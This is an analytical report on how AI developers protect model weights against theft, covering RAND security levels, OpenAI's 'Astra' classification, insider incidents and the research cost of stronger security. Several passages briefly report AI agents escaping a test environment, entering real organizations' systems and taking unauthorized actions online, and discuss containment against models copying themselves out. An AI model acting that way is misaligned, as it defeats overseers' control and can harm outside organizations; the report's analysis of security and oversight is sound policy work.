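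Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so hacking ability alone triggers no particular protection for a model's weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3, its main standard for weight security, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that target the company with advanced techniques. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February still sorted its protections into ASL-2 and ASL-3.

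Of the other developers' 2025 texts, Microsoft's came closest to protection against states. Once a model reached its High level, Microsoft wanted security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. For models at the Critical level, it expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, one of RAND's SL4 measures. It also wrote that security practices had to mature before they could protect such models. xAI promised only to keep its models from "a motivated non-state actor".

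| Developer | Protection for the weights | Does cyber ability alone call for protection against states? | Developer's reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 text | About SL2 | No | Defenders will adapt, and strong security slows research |
| OpenAI, High | List of standard practices | States not mentioned | High models only increase existing risks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI specifies the controls | Left open | Critical models create new kinds of risk |
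| Anthropic, 2026 text | No level for cyber | No | Cyber is in a separate compliance framework |
| Meta, 2025 text, since replaced | Protection against hacking and copying | States not mentioned | At the top level, only as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
| Microsoft, 2025 text | High: stops most criminals and insiders. Critical: its strongest measures | Possibly, at Critical | The necessary practices are immature |
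| Amazon, 2025 text | Measures against unauthorized access, no level | States not mentioned | A thief could remove the safeguards |
| xAI, 2025 text | Stops a motivated non-state actor | No | Applies to its models generally |

None of these texts commits a company to SL4 or SL5 because of cyber capability. Amazon's reason for protecting weights is essentially premise 4, that someone who steals the weights escapes the safeguards an account holder faces, but Amazon did not address which thieves could steal them.

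Companies have reasons to avoid stricter security promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though SaferAI notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is trivial for these companies, but a public finding that one had broken a security promise, such as by promising SL4 and having only SL3, would embarrass it. SaferAI also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

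### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI had to define a Critical standard while a model that might need one was already in development. It was also still dealing with its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet |
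| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical, tightened security and paused internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Classified Astra as Critical and restricted its most advanced cyber functions |
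| September 3 | Began the general release of Astra |

The August 7 measures included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", along with isolated test environments, restricted network access and more monitoring. OpenAI did not explain what the enhanced protections were or which attackers they were meant to stop.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail about the company's research systems. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It has redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced permanent access rights. Jobs involving Astra must meet the strictest version of these rules, and in mid-August a significant number of them had not yet moved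 to the new systems.

The network rule resembles the two independent layers that RAND requires at SL3, compared with four at SL4. OpenAI's description therefore fits a company working toward SL3 better than one close to SL4, although OpenAI has not rated itself.

In September OpenAI named two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI did not list theft as a path to harm, though a thief is also a malicious user. A thief could remove or leave out most of the safeguards OpenAI then described, including the model's refusals. In a test that used known tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

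#### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements. Some training and evaluation continued throughout August, so on a strict reading OpenAI did not halt development.

OpenAI has two reasonable answers. It could say that its new requirements were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. It could also say that on August 7 it had only been unable to rule out the Critical level, and that the safeguards were in place by the time it classified Astra on September 1. Outsiders cannot check either answer, because OpenAI has not published a Critical security standard that states what the controls must withstand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned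 in 2025 that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and that the people who later judge whether the safeguards suffice are the ones who want to continue.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework because models are now reaching thresholds that it mostly drafted in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The newest published version still appears to be the one from April 2025. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practice, concentrating on how it contains and monitors its models.

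### Keeping a model in and keeping thieves out

SaferAI uses "containment" for security controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out. In the summer of 2026 companies had an urgent reason to work on the second problem, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online during a British test.

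Some of this work also protects weights. By November OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it had cut off whole research clusters. A thief inside such a cluster would have more trouble sending out a terabyte of data. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside. This is a fair test of how a stolen model could help an intruder who was already there.

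But a system built to contain a model can still be vulnerable to spies. Containment depends on trustworthy staff, while several of the routes RAND describes for stealing weights begin with a bribed or planted employee. OpenAI's monitoring covers a model's reasoning and commands, so it would not detect an engineer with valid access copying a file by hand. Nor would it protect against a tampered chip or a compromised supplier.

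### The December assessments

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not confirm the report.

Free Press Journal (2026), which gives a fuller account of the article, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 itself is well below what it takes to stop a highly capable state such as China. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and was later deputy national security adviser, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

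Both companies responded to the Financial Times, according to the Greek site Newsit. Anthropic conceded it has to invest more to withstand advanced state attackers, and said protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security that companies and governments must handle together. OpenAI said security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Newsit reported.

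The rating is hard to verify. The article does not identify who made the assessments, and no company has published an independent audit against RAND's levels. Even an auditor would have to interpret the word "likely", which RAND does not define. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 also matters, because a company just below it might lose its weights to a very capable crime syndicate.

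#### What Anthropic disclosed itself

Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report, according to Free Press Journal, that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The claim about states therefore does not depend on anonymous sources. Anthropic also said that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the required level. It has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, but the remark about competitors is convenient for it, and it can't know their security in detail.

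The 186-page report also describes how Anthropic monitors insiders. The company reviews some internal activity after the fact, but as the security blog rud.is (2026) points out, this monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An attacker who recruited an employee it doesn't cover would be more likely to go unnoticed.

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic also confirmed that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale. This access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90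 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or breached the company's core network.

This is reassuring about the weights but less so about detection. The contractors were not spies, yet they used one of Anthropic's best models without authorization for two weeks before somebody outside the company noticed. Free access might satisfy a criminal, but a state that wanted the weights themselves would have had to go much further, and the case does not show how far it would have got.

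All of this comes from Anthropic, which chose what to include. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it has not left out the worst. That assumption seems fair for what the company knows, but it can't cover a theft that Anthropic has failed to detect.

#### Warnings inside OpenAI

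Some of OpenAI's former staff have criticized its security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter who said employees had raised concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. They argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects.

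In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has ruled on the charges, and nothing in the published account suggests that he was after model weights. If the charges are true, an employee with foreign contacts was prepared to spy on the company from inside, a threat that better software does not eliminate.

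OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It described its recent actions as evidence that the program was working. According to one of the newspaper's sources, the executive in charge of a new internal security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, which is some evidence that the company's priorities have changed.

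### What SL4 would cost in research speed

According to Rosen, better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain more strictly and limiting what employees can access. Each of these measures would slow researchers down.

Machine learning engineers constantly install and update other people's software, and on an isolated network someone has to inspect each package before it comes in. Limits on outgoing data hardly affect researchers who only read a model's answers, but experiments on the numbers inside a running model can produce far more data than the limits allow out, so that analysis also has to happen inside the protected network. Restricted access also means fewer people can experiment on the best model or see how a colleague solved a problem. The open code that worried OpenAI's staff presumably also helped them work quickly.

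Nobody has published a measurement of the burden SL4 places on a developer, since no developer claims to have reached it. OpenAI's experience over the summer gives a rough idea of the burden of much smaller changes. The company wrote that the new standards for its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, about 4 percent of a year. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could then do about 17 percent less of that work. This extra computing power is used to watch the model rather than guard the weights, and the delays included one-time engineering. But a company moving to SL4 would face one-time work on a larger scale and then a permanent slowdown.

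A small permanent slowdown can matter a lot in a close race. If a developer is two months ahead of its nearest competitor, and stricter security slows its research while the competitor continues as before, its lead shrinks a little every month.

| Slowdown | Lead lost in a year | Time until a two-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 40 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 8 months |

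Security burdens the developer whether or not anyone tries to steal the weights. The developer would bear only part of the harm from a theft, because a foreign spy service that used a stolen model against ministries and power companies would not take many of its customers. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore choose less security than the public would want. After leaving OpenAI, the researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries.

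A rule that bound all American developers would remove much of this problem, because they would all slow down together. Neuberger's remark suggests such a rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* does so more vaguely, asking governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI published it in October, after the summer's incidents, and did not need a law to improve its own security. Still, a company that expects to spend a lot on security has a sincere interest in making its competitors do the same.

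A common rule would not slow down Chinese developers. If American research became 10 percent slower, the lead of four to seven months over open models would shrink by 1.2 months in the first year. A successful theft would give one state the whole lead as soon as its copy was running, although the copy would fall behind when the developer finished its next model. A government could reasonably accept a slowdown that no company would choose alone if it thinks thefts are likely, or refuse if it thinks they are rare. The decision depends mostly on the probability of theft, which nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate well.

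Money alone would not be enough. Rosen thinks companies also need classified threat assessments and specialized help from the government, because private security teams do not know which methods foreign services use. RAND reached a similar conclusion about SL5 in 2024.

### Restricting a model that states could steal

A developer can decide that a model is too dangerous to sell without restrictions and still store its weights where it admits a state might get them. This seems inconsistent, and Anthropic's strongest models are an example. Fable 5, which is open to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, according to rud.is. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that block more requests. These classifiers are separate programs that a thief would not run, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

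OpenAI made a similar arrangement. It released Astra widely but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and, later, vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned other customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers accept these interruptions to keep criminals from using Astra's hacking ability, but the interruptions do not make the weights harder to steal.

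The restrictions make sense as a response to beginners and lone criminals, who can open an account but could not steal the weights. Filters and invitation-only access stop many of them, cost relatively little and take weeks to set up, whereas protection against states would cost much more, take years and stop a few highly capable attackers.

Selling access to a model also adds less to the risk of theft than it may seem, because the weights exist from the end of training whether or not the company sells access. In August Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A state would probably rather steal that model than any on sale, and Anthropic could not have protected it by keeping it from customers. A developer that considers the risk from states unacceptable has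 to isolate the model or not train it.

Release does add some risk, because the company has to run copies on many more machines, often in other companies' data centers, and more people maintain them. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview show that outside partners can open paths that a developer does not know about. A company could reduce this exposure by serving its most capable model from a few well-guarded sites, but service would be slower and it would have fewer customers. It can't do this if it serves the same weights to the public behind a filter.

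The slow pace of security work helps explain the choice at release. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it could not have reached SL4 in time to protect the model. If open models of similar ability appear in early 2027, as the head start measured so far suggests, there will be little reason left to steal Astra by the time SL4 is ready. Strong security begun in September 2026 would mainly protect Astra's successors.
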